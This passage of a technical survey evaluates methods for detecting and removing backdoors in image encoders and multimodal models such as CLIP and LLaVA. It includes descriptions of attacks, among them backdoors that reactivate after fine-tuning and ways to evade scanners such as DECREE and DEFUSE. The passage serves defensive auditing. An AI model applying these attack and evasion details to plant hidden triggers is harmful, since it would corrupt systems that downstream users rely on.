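The loss falls as the model's output for class c rises relative to its highest output for any other class. The limit on the right prevents any pixel value from changing by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. After 32 steps, the program tests δ on new images. A class is suspicious if δ succeeds unusually often and the loss is unusually low compared with other classes. The program combines the two measures into a score, with a default threshold of 2.

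Jindal and colleagues prompt-tuned five models on each of ten datasets, one clean and four with different backdoors. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. A version of Neural Cleanse adapted to these models had an AUC of 0.495, which is about chance. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, but most of these triggers were spread across the whole image.

| Scanner | AUC | Targets correctly named, out of 40 |
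|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 |

Since 40 of the 50 models were backdoored, a scanner that flagged every model would have been right 80% of the time. CLIP-Inspector did better mainly because it wrongly flagged only one of the ten clean models, but ten is too few to give a reliable false positive rate. It also missed two backdoored models. All three errors came from datasets with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. The list of possible targets always included the true one, which an auditor can't guarantee.

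The researchers also designed an attack to evade the scanner by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. CLIP-Inspector still found eight of the ten backdoors, and the attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 64%.

Jindal and colleagues used the recovered triggers to repair the backdoored models, adding them to correctly labelled images and training the models a little further. The attacks' average success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, with almost no change in accuracy. The same training reduced the success rate only to 64.6% without a trigger, and to 47.0% with a trigger recovered for the wrong class. The scanner had therefore found patterns that worked much like the attackers' own triggers.

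These experiments show that a downstream model can have a backdoor even when its encoder is clean. The backdoor can also come from the developer's own training images. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a CIFAR-10 classifier on a clean encoder and poisoned 20% of the target class's images. The trigger then worked 92% of the time.

CLIP-Inspector doesn't show whether a backdoor is in the image encoder or the learned prompts. Jindal and colleagues also used the same method to detect backdoors in three CLIP image encoders that had no learned prompts. After a positive result, an auditor can compare the encoder's weights with the official release, then replace the learned prompts with ordinary captions and try the recovered trigger again. If the trigger stops working, the prompts are the more likely source.

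### Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Fine-tuning an encoder changes the weights that hold the backdoor, and the effect depends on how much of the network the developer trains. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) cites the Latent Backdoor attack, whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the developer fine-tuned every layer. In the paper's own tests of full fine-tuning, four older attacks often succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time. BadEncoder was not among them, so these results don't establish that full fine-tuning would remove it.

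Many developers don't fine-tune that much anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that limited computing power often restricts them to the last few layers.

Full fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. In an attack designed by Jin and colleagues, the attacker first simulates a developer's fine-tuning to find a trigger that will work afterwards. The attacker trains the encoder on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, then trains it to stop responding to the trigger. When a developer later fine-tunes the encoder on clean images, it responds to the trigger again. Across the main tests, fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate by an average of 57 percentage points.

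In one test, the attacker used aerial photographs from one dataset and the developer fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on another. The fine-tuned model labeled 94% of triggered images "parking lot", the attacker's target. On a stricter measure, the trigger changed the label to "parking lot" for 87% of the images that showed something else, compared with 18% for the best older attack. The attacker has to guess the developer's kind of task and collect suitable images. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks.

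Auditors should scan the finished model even if the downloaded encoder passed its tests, and scan again after any further fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against their attack. Six of them, including Neural Cleanse and the encoder scanner DECREE, either could not reliably remove the backdoor without substantially reducing accuracy or failed after the model was fine-tuned further on clean data. CLIP-Inspector detected and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on CLIP models.

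### Multimodal language models

Liu and Zhang's attack on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 shows how an inherited backdoor affects a system that answers in sentences. They counted an attack as successful if the system's caption described the main content of the attacker's chosen picture. In one example, LLaVA described a triggered photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. LLaVA can also maintain the false description through a series of questions.

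The trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% across eight benchmarks. With the trigger present, on two sets of questions about images, LLaVA got 54% of the yes-or-no questions right, close to guessing, and 15% of the open-ended ones. Without the trigger, its benchmark scores were only 1.4 points lower on average than with a clean encoder. Both systems kept the encoder frozen, so these results don't show whether the backdoor would survive if a developer fine-tuned the encoder along with the language model.

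Liu and Zhang note that Neural Cleanse and ABS don't apply to this attack because there is no target class for them to find. An auditor could instead look for a pattern that makes the system describe many images the same way, but a clean encoder may respond to such patterns too. Liu and Zhang optimised a faint pattern against LLaVA's clean CLIP encoder, and it produced the chosen description for 10% to 53% of images, depending on the dataset. With MiniGPT-4's clean encoder, the figure was never above 3%. Finding a pattern that works on some images is therefore not enough to show that LLaVA's encoder has a backdoor.

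## Scanning the encoder without labels or a classifier

Neural Cleanse and ABS can miss a backdoor whose target isn't among the classifier's labels. An auditor who scans the encoder itself doesn't have to guess which classes the attacker targeted. Feng and colleagues published a scanner for this purpose, DECREE, in 2023. The auditor needs the encoder's weights and about 1,000 ordinary images, but doesn't need labels, a downstream classifier or knowledge of the target.

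For a backdoor to work on any image, the encoder has to give all triggered images nearly the same embedding. In Feng and colleagues' example, the average similarity was 0.99, against 0.29 in a clean encoder. Without knowing the trigger, an auditor can use DECREE to search for the smallest pattern that makes images' embeddings this similar, wherever in the embedding space they end up.

### How the search works

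As in Neural Cleanse, a trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

The equation printed in the paper instead defines the mask as the share of each pixel that stays. Feng and colleagues can't have intended this, because the next step is to make the mask as small as possible. If a mask of zero meant replacing everything, all the stamped images would be identical and every encoder would appear to have a backdoor with a trigger of size zero. When Jin and colleagues re-implemented DECREE in 2026, they kept the printed form of the mask but measured the trigger's size as one minus the mask's value, which is the share replaced.

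With x′ᵢ as the i-th of N stamped images and E as the encoder, the loss is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, with a minus sign:

$$\mathcal{L}(m, \Delta) = -\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_i),\,E(x'_j)\big)$$

The program then looks for the smallest mask that keeps the average similarity above 0.99:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m, \Delta) < -0.99$$

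The average includes each image paired with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. This hardly matters with 128 images in a batch, since the other pairs must still average 0.9899.

In practice, the search goes like this:

1. The program starts with a random mask and pattern.
2. It stamps them on a batch of images and computes the embeddings.
3. It adjusts the mask and pattern to raise the similarity if it is too low, and to shrink the mask.
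4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then measures the final mask.

Jin and colleagues' version runs for 400 rounds and minimises the sum of the trigger's size, ten times any shortfall in similarity, and a small term that favours smooth masks.

Some mask will always satisfy the constraint, even for a clean encoder, because replacing the whole image makes all the inputs the same. But a clean encoder gives unrelated images very different embeddings, so the pattern has to cover much of each image to bring them together. A small pattern is enough for a backdoored encoder, because the attacker has trained it so that the pattern overrides the rest of the image.

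To compare encoders that take images of different sizes, Feng and colleagues divide the size of the mask by the largest value an input image can have. They call the result the proportionate norm:

$$\mathcal{PL}^1(E) = \frac{\lVert m \rVert_1}{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_1}$$

Here x̂ is the input with the largest possible sum of pixel values, such as an all-white image. The norm is in effect the share of the image that the trigger replaces. DECREE flags the encoder as backdoored if the norm is below 0.1.

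### Two encoders, one clean and one backdoored

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 3,072 values in all. A norm of 0.1 therefore corresponds to about 307 values, or 102 completely replaced pixels, which is roughly a 10 × 10 square. Replacing 205 pixels halfway would give the same norm.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with two ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR10. The attacker's trigger was a white 10 × 10 square in the lower right corner.

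| Trigger | Sum of mask values | Equivalent in whole pixels | Norm | DECREE's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the clean encoder | 472.7 | 158 | 0.154 | Clean |
| Recovered from the backdoored encoder | 143.7 | 48 | 0.047 | Backdoored |
| The attacker's own | 300.0 | 100 | 0.098 | – |

The recovered trigger is about half the size of the real one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger during the attack, so a smaller pattern can activate the backdoor.

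The recovered pattern tended to gather near the corner where the real trigger was in the backdoored encoders, but was spread across the whole picture in the clean ones. The pattern doesn't directly identify the target, but with a CLIP encoder, an auditor could try to find the target by comparing the embeddings of images stamped with it to those of likely captions.

### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The attackers' targets were a traffic sign, a house number and a truck. Some attacks used a picture as the target and others used captions.

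| Encoders | Image size | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 32 × 32 | 2 of 30 | 90 of 90 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-34 | 32 × 32 | 0 of 30 | 90 of 90 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 32 × 32 | 0 of 15 | 45 of 45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| CLIP, picture as target | 224 × 224 | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| CLIP, captions as target | 224 × 224 | 0 of 12 | 33 of 36 |
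| **Total** | | **2 of 111** | **330 of 333** |

All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target captions contained the word "one". Feng and colleagues point out that such an attack uses many captions, such as "a photo of a" and "a blurry photo of the" followed by the target word. The embeddings of triggered images are therefore less similar to one another than they would be if the target were a single picture. A slightly higher threshold would have caught all three, but the auditor would have to know that the attack used captions.

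The backdoors in this test were all strong. For picture targets, Feng and colleagues included an encoder only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the downstream classifier. For caption targets, they required a minimum score on Carlini and Terzis's measure of backdoor strength. The test therefore shows that DECREE can detect backdoors that work almost perfectly, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect weaker ones that an attacker might still find useful.

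The CLIP results also come from a narrow set of encoders. Feng and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they fine-tuned a downloaded CLIP encoder on ImageNet. Their clean encoders therefore vary less than a dozen separately trained CLIP models would. According to their code's web page, they also planted the caption backdoors by fine-tuning, using triggered images paired with the target captions. DECREE's success on these encoders makes it likely, but not certain, that it would also work on an encoder trained from scratch on poisoned data, as in Carlini and Terzis's experiments.

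A DECREE scan took 15 to 20 seconds on the smaller CIFAR10 encoders. ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 3 to 10 minutes on classifiers built on the same encoders, not counting the time to train the classifiers. DECREE is faster mainly because it searches for one trigger per encoder instead of one per class.

DECREE also works without images from the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR10 encoders using STL-10 images, and the norms still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. All the CLIP scans used substitute images too. The number of images made little difference. For one type of backdoored encoder, the average norm was 0.037 with 1,000 images and 0.034 with 50.

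### Where the threshold of 0.1 came from

Feng and colleagues set the threshold to "a pre-defined value" and then checked whether it was suitable by planting triggers of five sizes in CIFAR10 encoders, five encoders per size, and measuring the recovered triggers. They don't describe choosing the threshold on one set of encoders and testing it on another.

| Attacker's trigger | Share of the image it covers | Average norm of the recovered trigger |
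|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.0% | 0.044 |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.049 |

All the norms were well below 0.1. Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker wouldn't use a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image because it would be too easy to notice, so 0.1 should be high enough.

This argument about missed backdoors is reasonable for small images but doesn't apply well to larger ones. In an ImageNet encoder, where the attacker's 24 × 24 trigger covered only 1.1% of the picture, the recovered trigger had a norm of 0.053, making it more than four times as large as the real one. The trigger's colour also affects the norm. On CIFAR10 encoders, changing the square from white to green raised the average norm from 0.037 to 0.082, most of the way to the threshold.

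The argument also doesn't cover false alarms, which depend on the norms of clean encoders, and those vary a lot. For example, Feng and colleagues report norms of 0.111 for a clean ImageNet ResNet-50, 0.118 for a clean CIFAR10 ResNet-34 and 0.167 for a clean CLIP ResNet-50. The first two are only just above the threshold. In Liu and Zhang's tests of DECREE on two larger encoders, the clean norm was roughly 0.2 for a CLIP transformer and 0.5 for EVA. DECREE would therefore pass an EVA encoder with a norm of 0.2, which is normal for the CLIP transformer but suspiciously low for EVA.

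Across all 444 encoders, the norm had an AUC of 0.998, so a backdoored encoder almost always had a lower norm than a clean one. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, which suggests that the norm is informative even if 0.1 is the wrong cut-off for some architectures. Since a scan takes little compute, an auditor can also run DECREE on several reference encoders with the same architecture as the suspect one and compare their norms with its own. The references should come from independent sources, because a copy of a backdoored encoder would make the suspect one look normal.

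A low norm doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues note that trigger inversion sometimes finds a pattern that fools a model for other reasons, which causes false positives. The encoder could also have learned an unintended trigger from its training data, as apparently happened with the birthday cake in OpenCLIP.

### Triggers that DECREE misses

DECREE is designed for triggers that are fixed (the attacker uses the same pattern every time), patch-like (the pattern covers a limited area) and universal (it works on images of every kind). It does not handle triggers made of text, which would require searching over words instead of pixel values.

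Feng and colleagues tested the method on three further attacks that poison the training data. It detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a norm of about 0.08. It missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, both with norms of about 0.23. CTRL spreads a faint trigger across the whole image, which a search for a small patch is not designed to find. SSL-Backdoor does use a patch, but Feng and colleagues attribute the miss to the attack's weakness, as it succeeded less than 10% of the time in this test.

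Later tests make both misses look more serious. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that SSL-Backdoor succeeded 32% to 48% of the time and CTRL 36% to 82%, depending on the dataset and training method. They reported that DECREE's accuracy on these attacks was about 50%, no better than guessing when half the encoders are clean.

CTRL's success rates show that some whole-image triggers work on self-supervised encoders. Feng and colleagues had earlier concluded that such triggers could hardly work on these encoders, and they had reason to consider them a minor problem. When they replaced BadEncoder's patch with two whole-image triggers from earlier work on classifiers, the attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes.

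An attacker who knew about DECREE could avoid detection, but in Feng and colleagues' test this reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%. Evading DECREE doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor that much. Liu and Zhang's later attack on multimodal language models also escaped detection, with norms of 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, and still succeeded nearly every time.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes CLIP models whose trigger is something the picture shows, such as a clock or a cushion, rather than an added pattern. DECREE detected none of the ten backdoored models in that study. A norm above the threshold therefore rules out only one kind of backdoor, and only as confidently as the tests on strong patch triggers allow.

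### The 2026 re-test

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method for screening individual images with several older defences, including DECREE. It measures performance with AUPRC, which summarises how well a score ranks triggered images above clean ones. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives roughly the share of triggered images, which appears to be about half here.

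| Attack | What the attacker changes | Attack success rate | DECREE's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP backdoor (Carlini and Terzis) | Training data | 95.2% | 0.95 |
| BadCLIP | Weights | 88.9% | 0.78 |
| BLTO | Training data | 87.2% | 0.72 |
| CTRL | Training data | 63.6% | 0.60 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Training data | 51.2% | 0.49 |
| BadEncoder | Weights | 84.1% | 0.48 |
| DRUPE | Weights | 99.8% | 0.47 |

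The BadCLIP in this table is an attack on CLIP's encoders, unrelated to the prompt-tuning attack of the same name.

The result for BadEncoder need not contradict the original test, in which DECREE caught every encoder with this type of backdoor, because the two tests measured different things. Feng and colleagues tested whether DECREE could tell if an encoder was backdoored, and they counted correct answers over hundreds of encoders. Chen, Gui and colleagues took encoders they knew were backdoored and tested whether DECREE could identify the images that contained the trigger. An AUPRC of 0.48 means that DECREE's scores were useless for picking out those images, not that it would miss half of all BadEncoder encoders. Chen, Gui and colleagues don't explain how they turned a scan of a whole encoder into a score for each image, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from that conversion.

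The set-ups differed in other ways too. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained the encoder with a different self-supervised method, SimSiam. They used 224 × 224 images throughout, while about two thirds of the original encoders took 32 × 32 images. Their default trigger was a 50 × 50 patch covering 5% of the image, while the original triggers covered 9.8% of the small images and 1.1% of the large ones. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' tests, the BadEncoder attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, so Feng and colleagues would have excluded it as too weak.

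Resolution alone is unlikely to explain the gap. DECREE detected BadEncoder on 224 × 224 images in the original test. Liu and Zhang also used it to scan whole encoders, including a CLIP model that takes 336 × 336 images, and it flagged BadEncoder in both CLIP and EVA. The gap most likely arose because Chen, Gui and colleagues used DECREE for a task it wasn't designed for, although the weaker attack may have contributed.

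Their result for DRUPE is more worrying. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, well within the range that DECREE is supposed to handle. Its designers, five of whom also co-wrote the DECREE paper, aimed to make triggered images harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. If they succeeded, a low score would be expected, but a test on individual images can't show whether DECREE would flag the encoder.

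DECREE's best result, 0.95, was on the CLIP backdoor from Carlini and Terzis. At the threshold Chen, Gui and colleagues used, it found 77% of the triggered images, and 97% of the images it flagged contained the trigger. For BadEncoder, DRUPE and SSL-Backdoor, it found only 0.1% of the triggered images. An auditor shouldn't rely on DECREE to screen images, but these figures are not a reason to stop using it to scan encoders.

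### SSL-Cleanse

Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse to detect the two attacks that DECREE missed. It returns to Neural Cleanse's class-by-class search, but uses clusters of similar images in place of labelled classes.

The program first computes embeddings for a set of unlabelled images, typically 10% the size of the training set. To choose the number of clusters, it groups the embeddings using each candidate number and measures how much closer each image is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. It then looks for the point where the curve of this measure against the number of clusters bends most sharply. On a dataset with 100 classes, the standard version of this procedure found only 20 clusters because the curve was noisy. Averaging neighbouring points on the curve gave the correct number and raised detection accuracy by 30 points, to 80%.

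Next, the program searches for a trigger that moves images from other clusters into each cluster in turn. Let a be an image from the cluster and b′ a stamped image from elsewhere. For an encoder f, the program minimises

$$-\cos\big(f(a),\,f(b')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the stamped image's embedding becomes more like that of a, and the second keeps the mask small. The program runs a second search that replaces the size of the mask with the total strength of the trigger, ‖m · Δ‖₁, so that it can find faint triggers spread over the whole picture. It then applies the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse and flags the encoder if any cluster's trigger is unusually small or faint compared with the others.

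This comparison within a single encoder avoids DECREE's difficulty with a fixed threshold, since an architecture that generally needs large triggers will need them for most clusters. But the method can only find a target that resembles something in the auditor's images. If the target is a house number and the auditor has only pictures of animals, no cluster will correspond to it. All the attacks in the test used targets from the encoder's training data, so they don't show how often this would cause a miss.

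Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders, half of them backdoored. They used two datasets and three self-supervised training methods, and the scanner was right 81.3% of the time. The detailed results give a detection rate and a false positive rate for each attack:

| Attack | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor (patch) | 207 of 300 (69%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
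| CTRL (whole image) | 243 of 300 (81%) | 38 of 300 (13%) |
| **Total** | **450 of 600 (75%)** | **74 of 600 (12%)** |

SSL-Cleanse thus missed a quarter of the backdoors and flagged about one clean encoder in eight. These error rates are much higher than DECREE's, but SSL-Cleanse was tested on backdoors that were harder to find. Most of them succeeded less than half the time on downstream images, while nearly all the backdoors in DECREE's tests worked almost perfectly. A false positive rate of 12% is still high for a scanner that people might use on large numbers of downloaded encoders, most of them presumably clean.

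A scan using 10% of ImageNet-100, a dataset of about 127,000 images, takes about 20 minutes. Using fewer images can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the scan used 5% of the training set instead of 10%.

Zheng and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to repair the encoder. They trained it further with the triggers added to half the images, teaching it to give those images the same embeddings as clean ones. The attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about one percentage point. The repair takes about 7 minutes, so after a positive result an auditor could repair a copy of the encoder and continue investigating the original.

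SSL-Cleanse detected only one of the ten CLIP models backdoored with concepts as triggers in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion*. Its search adds a pattern to the image and has no obvious way to represent a concept such as the presence of a clock.

### Scanning CLIP with a list of captions

CLIP-Inspector has the best published results of any recent detector, but its score of 47 correct out of 50 was on prompt-tuned models. To test it on backdoors in the encoder itself, Jindal and colleagues fully fine-tuned three CLIP models to respond to different patterns and ran the scanner without changing its settings.

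| Trigger pattern | Success rate of the attacker's trigger | Success rate of the recovered trigger | Anomaly score (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.7% | 98.8% | 6.15 |
| Triangle | 86.1% | 96.9% | 5.93 |
| Written text | 94.7% | 62.4% | 4.38 |

All three scores were more than twice the threshold, even the one for the written text, whose recovered trigger worked much less reliably than the attacker's. This is promising because the patterns were blended into the image, but three encoders are far too few to estimate how often the scanner would miss a backdoor.

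CLIP-Inspector also lacks some advantages of an encoder-level scan. It needs the attacker's target to be on its list of captions, and checking 50 captions takes up to an hour on a high-end graphics processor. An auditor who knows what a system has to recognise can write that list. For a CLIP encoder whose future uses are unknown, it makes more sense to start with DECREE and then run CLIP-Inspector on the captions an attacker would most likely choose.

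## Checking individual inputs when the encoder cannot be cleared

An encoder can pass both DECREE and CLIP-Inspector and still have a backdoor, because each scanner covers only some kinds of trigger and target. An auditor who can't rule out a backdoor can instead check whether each image that reaches the system activates one. The auditor doesn't have to search for the trigger, because an attacker must submit it to use the backdoor. The methods below work from embeddings, without the encoder's weights, so they can also be used when the encoder is behind an API.

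The drawback is that a backdoor does nothing until someone uses it. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), who developed one of these methods in *DeDe*, point out that the harmful behaviour needs both a backdoored encoder and a triggered image. If no triggered image arrives, there are no alarms whether or not the encoder is backdoored, so a year without them may only mean that the attacker has not yet used the backdoor.

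Alarms are also ambiguous, because most of these detectors flag some clean images. To check whether an alarm points to a backdoor in the encoder, an auditor could copy the suspicious part of the image onto unrelated images. If all their embeddings move to the same place, the encoder has a working trigger.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

DeDe uses a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into an image. If a trigger causes the encoder to give a photograph of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder should produce something like an aeroplane, or a muddled image, and neither will match the photograph.

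An embedding leaves out most visual detail, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original image, which supply colours and textures. During training, it receives about 10% of the image. During testing, it receives only 1%, which forces it to rely more on the embedding. The score is the squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt image:

$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - h(f(x),\, x_{\mathrm{vis}}) \rVert_2^2$$

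Here f is the suspect encoder, h is the decoder and x_vis is the visible part of the image. DeDe flags an image if its score is more than 1.5 times the average score during training. The auditor needs embeddings and a set of unlabelled images to train the decoder. These images can come from a different dataset than the one used to train the encoder, and up to 1% of them can be poisoned.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on five attacks, with triggers in half the test images, and got AUCs from 0.912 to 1. But they adjusted two settings for CTRL, the attack with a faint whole-image trigger, and an auditor wouldn't know to do this. Their published error rates may also be optimistic. For all five attacks, the share of triggered images missed was almost equal to the share of clean images flagged. This would happen if the program flagged the half of the images with the highest scores, which works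 only when half of them are triggered.

DeDe did much worse when Chen, Gui and colleagues tested it against their own method, DEFUSE. Guessing would score about 0.5 in every column of this table:

| Attack | DeDe, original test (AUC) | DeDe, re-test (AUPRC) | DEFUSE (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP backdoor (Carlini and Terzis) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
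| BLTO | – | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| CTRL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| SSL-Backdoor | – | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Chen, Gui and colleagues blame image size. They used 224 × 224 images and write that the original test used 64 × 64. Larger images are harder to rebuild, and pixel differences become a less reliable measure of whether two images show the same thing. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues describe using 224 × 224 images for CLIP, where DeDe got its perfect score.

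Their other explanation is that the visible patches show enough of the image for the decoder to rebuild it without using the corrupted embedding. They tested this on 32 × 32 traffic signs by shrinking the trigger, which left more of the clean image for the decoder to use. With a 4 × 4 trigger, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but the rebuilt images closely resembled the originals and DeDe's AUC fell to 0.824. This suggests that small triggers are a weakness of DeDe at any resolution.

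DEFUSE therefore has its image generator work from the suspect encoder's embedding instead of image patches, and it doesn't compare pixels. The generator is based on Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates images from text prompts by removing noise step by step. A small added layer converts the embedding into four vectors that replace the prompt. Chen, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned this layer and part of the model on clean images, so that the model learned to generate a picture with the same content as the image that produced the embedding.

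The generated picture may show the same kind of dog in a different pose, so DEFUSE compares the two pictures' content. It uses a separate reference encoder φ, by default DINOv2, a public model trained without labels. With x̂ as the generated picture, the score is

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(\hat{x})\big)$$

A low score means that the suspect encoder's embedding doesn't match the image content captured by the reference encoder. Comparing by DINOv2 similarity gave a much higher AUC than comparing by pixel distance, with 0.931 versus 0.689 on BadEncoder and 0.997 versus 0.735 on the CLIP backdoor.

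DEFUSE had the best AUPRC, or tied for it, on all seven attacks, with scores from 0.81 to 0.96. A local outlier detector also reached 0.96 on the CLIP backdoor, and DECREE scored slightly lower. But DEFUSE still made many errors. If half the images had triggers, its published precision and recall imply that it flagged 8% to 23% of the clean images, depending on the attack.

Some of those errors may occur because clean images with several objects or crowded scenes tend to get lower scores than images with one clear subject. DEFUSE could still detect triggered images of unfamiliar kinds without retraining. It caught 87% of triggered chest X-rays and flagged 17% of clean ones. On one set of aerial photographs, it caught 80% of triggered images and flagged 2% of clean ones.

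An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add faint noise to a triggered image to raise its score. This reduced the AUC to 0.78 in one test. Adding random noise to the images before checking them raised the AUC to 0.90 again, but the attacker in this test hadn't prepared for that step.

### Hiding parts of the image

A trigger overrides the rest of the image, so hiding the background barely changes the embedding, but hiding the trigger changes it abruptly. Several detectors test for this abrupt change, and they work without a decoder or reference encoder.

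*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) places a square mask at many positions on the image and compares each masked version's embedding with the original's. It fills each mask with random pixels so that an attacker can't design a trigger to match the mask. In one example, most similarities were below 0.7 when the mask covered at least a quarter of the trigger, and most were above 0.9 when it covered less. TrojanDec flags an image if its similarities form two clusters instead of one. The method needs only queries to the encoder, not clean images, but it assumes that the trigger is a patch.

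Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) use a similar idea for CLIP in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. Their program, CLIPGuard, hides one grid cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It outlines objects in the most sensitive cells, replaces each object with plausible background and computes

$$\mathrm{Score}(r) = \alpha\,\Delta e_r + \beta\,\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_r$$

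The first term measures how far the embedding moves when region r is replaced, and the second measures how much the image's similarity to its best-matching captions falls. If the score is high, CLIPGuard passes the repaired image to CLIP, so the user still gets an answer.

In tests on STL-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, CLIPGuard reduced attack success rates to as low as 1.05%, and accuracy on ordinary images was as high as 86.34%. It relies on a threshold that varies by dataset and would be hard to set without examples of triggered images.

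Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, hide the image gradually:

1. The program divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and hides the 256 patches in random order, one more at each step.
2. It computes an embedding at each step and keeps the first three quarters of the sequence, about 192 embeddings. Beyond that point, even clean images have lost too much to be useful.
3. It measures the average distance among the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant s to get a radius r.
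4. It groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links nearby points if they are within the radius. If this produces more than one group, the program flags the image.

With e₁ to e₅ as the first five embeddings, the radius is

$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

In a triggered image, hiding the first few patches barely changes the embedding, so the radius is tiny. When enough of the trigger is hidden, the embedding moves much further than the radius and starts a second group. A clean image's embedding changes a little from the beginning, which gives a larger radius, and it usually changes gradually enough after that to stay in one group.

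BackdoorIDS needs only embeddings and the image itself. It does depend on s, which Huang, Li and colleagues set to 5 for small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. They tested it on images of which 5% had triggers, and ran DeDe on the same images with a decoder trained on STL-10:

| Attack and encoder | BackdoorIDS: triggered images caught | BackdoorIDS: clean images flagged | DeDe: triggered images caught | DeDe: clean images flagged |
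|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% | 25.3% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| Liu and Zhang's attack, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 29.7% |

The last row matters most for an auditor because DECREE had missed this attack when scanning the encoder. The attack's trigger covers the whole image, so BackdoorIDS isn't limited to detecting patches. DeDe did worse than random guessing on this attack, flagging a larger share of clean images than of triggered ones.

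The misses on DRUPE are less serious than they look because only 49% of the missed images activated the backdoor. About 8% of all triggered images therefore both escaped detection and activated it.

BackdoorIDS's false positive rates are too high for many live systems. A coarser 8 × 8 grid reduces them. For BadCLIP on the ViT-B/32 encoder, it cut the rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also lowered the share of triggered images caught from 95.8% to 86.4%. The order in which the program hides the patches has little effect on the results, but JPEG compression can greatly reduce detection. For BadCLIP on the same encoder, detection failed completely at quality settings below 40.

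### Comparing the embedding with other encoders

Separately trained encoders tend to place the same images close together, even when their architectures and training methods differ. The Platonic Representation Defense, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DEFUSE, relies on this similarity. If several encoders place an image near ships and the suspect encoder places it near trucks, somebody may have tampered with the suspect encoder.

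Encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so the program first learns to convert them into comparable ones. With h_s as the converted embedding from the suspect encoder and h_k as those from K reference encoders, the score is

$$E = -\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) - \beta$$

E, called an energy, is low when the embeddings fit together and high when they don't. The constants α and β are learned in training, along with the conversion.

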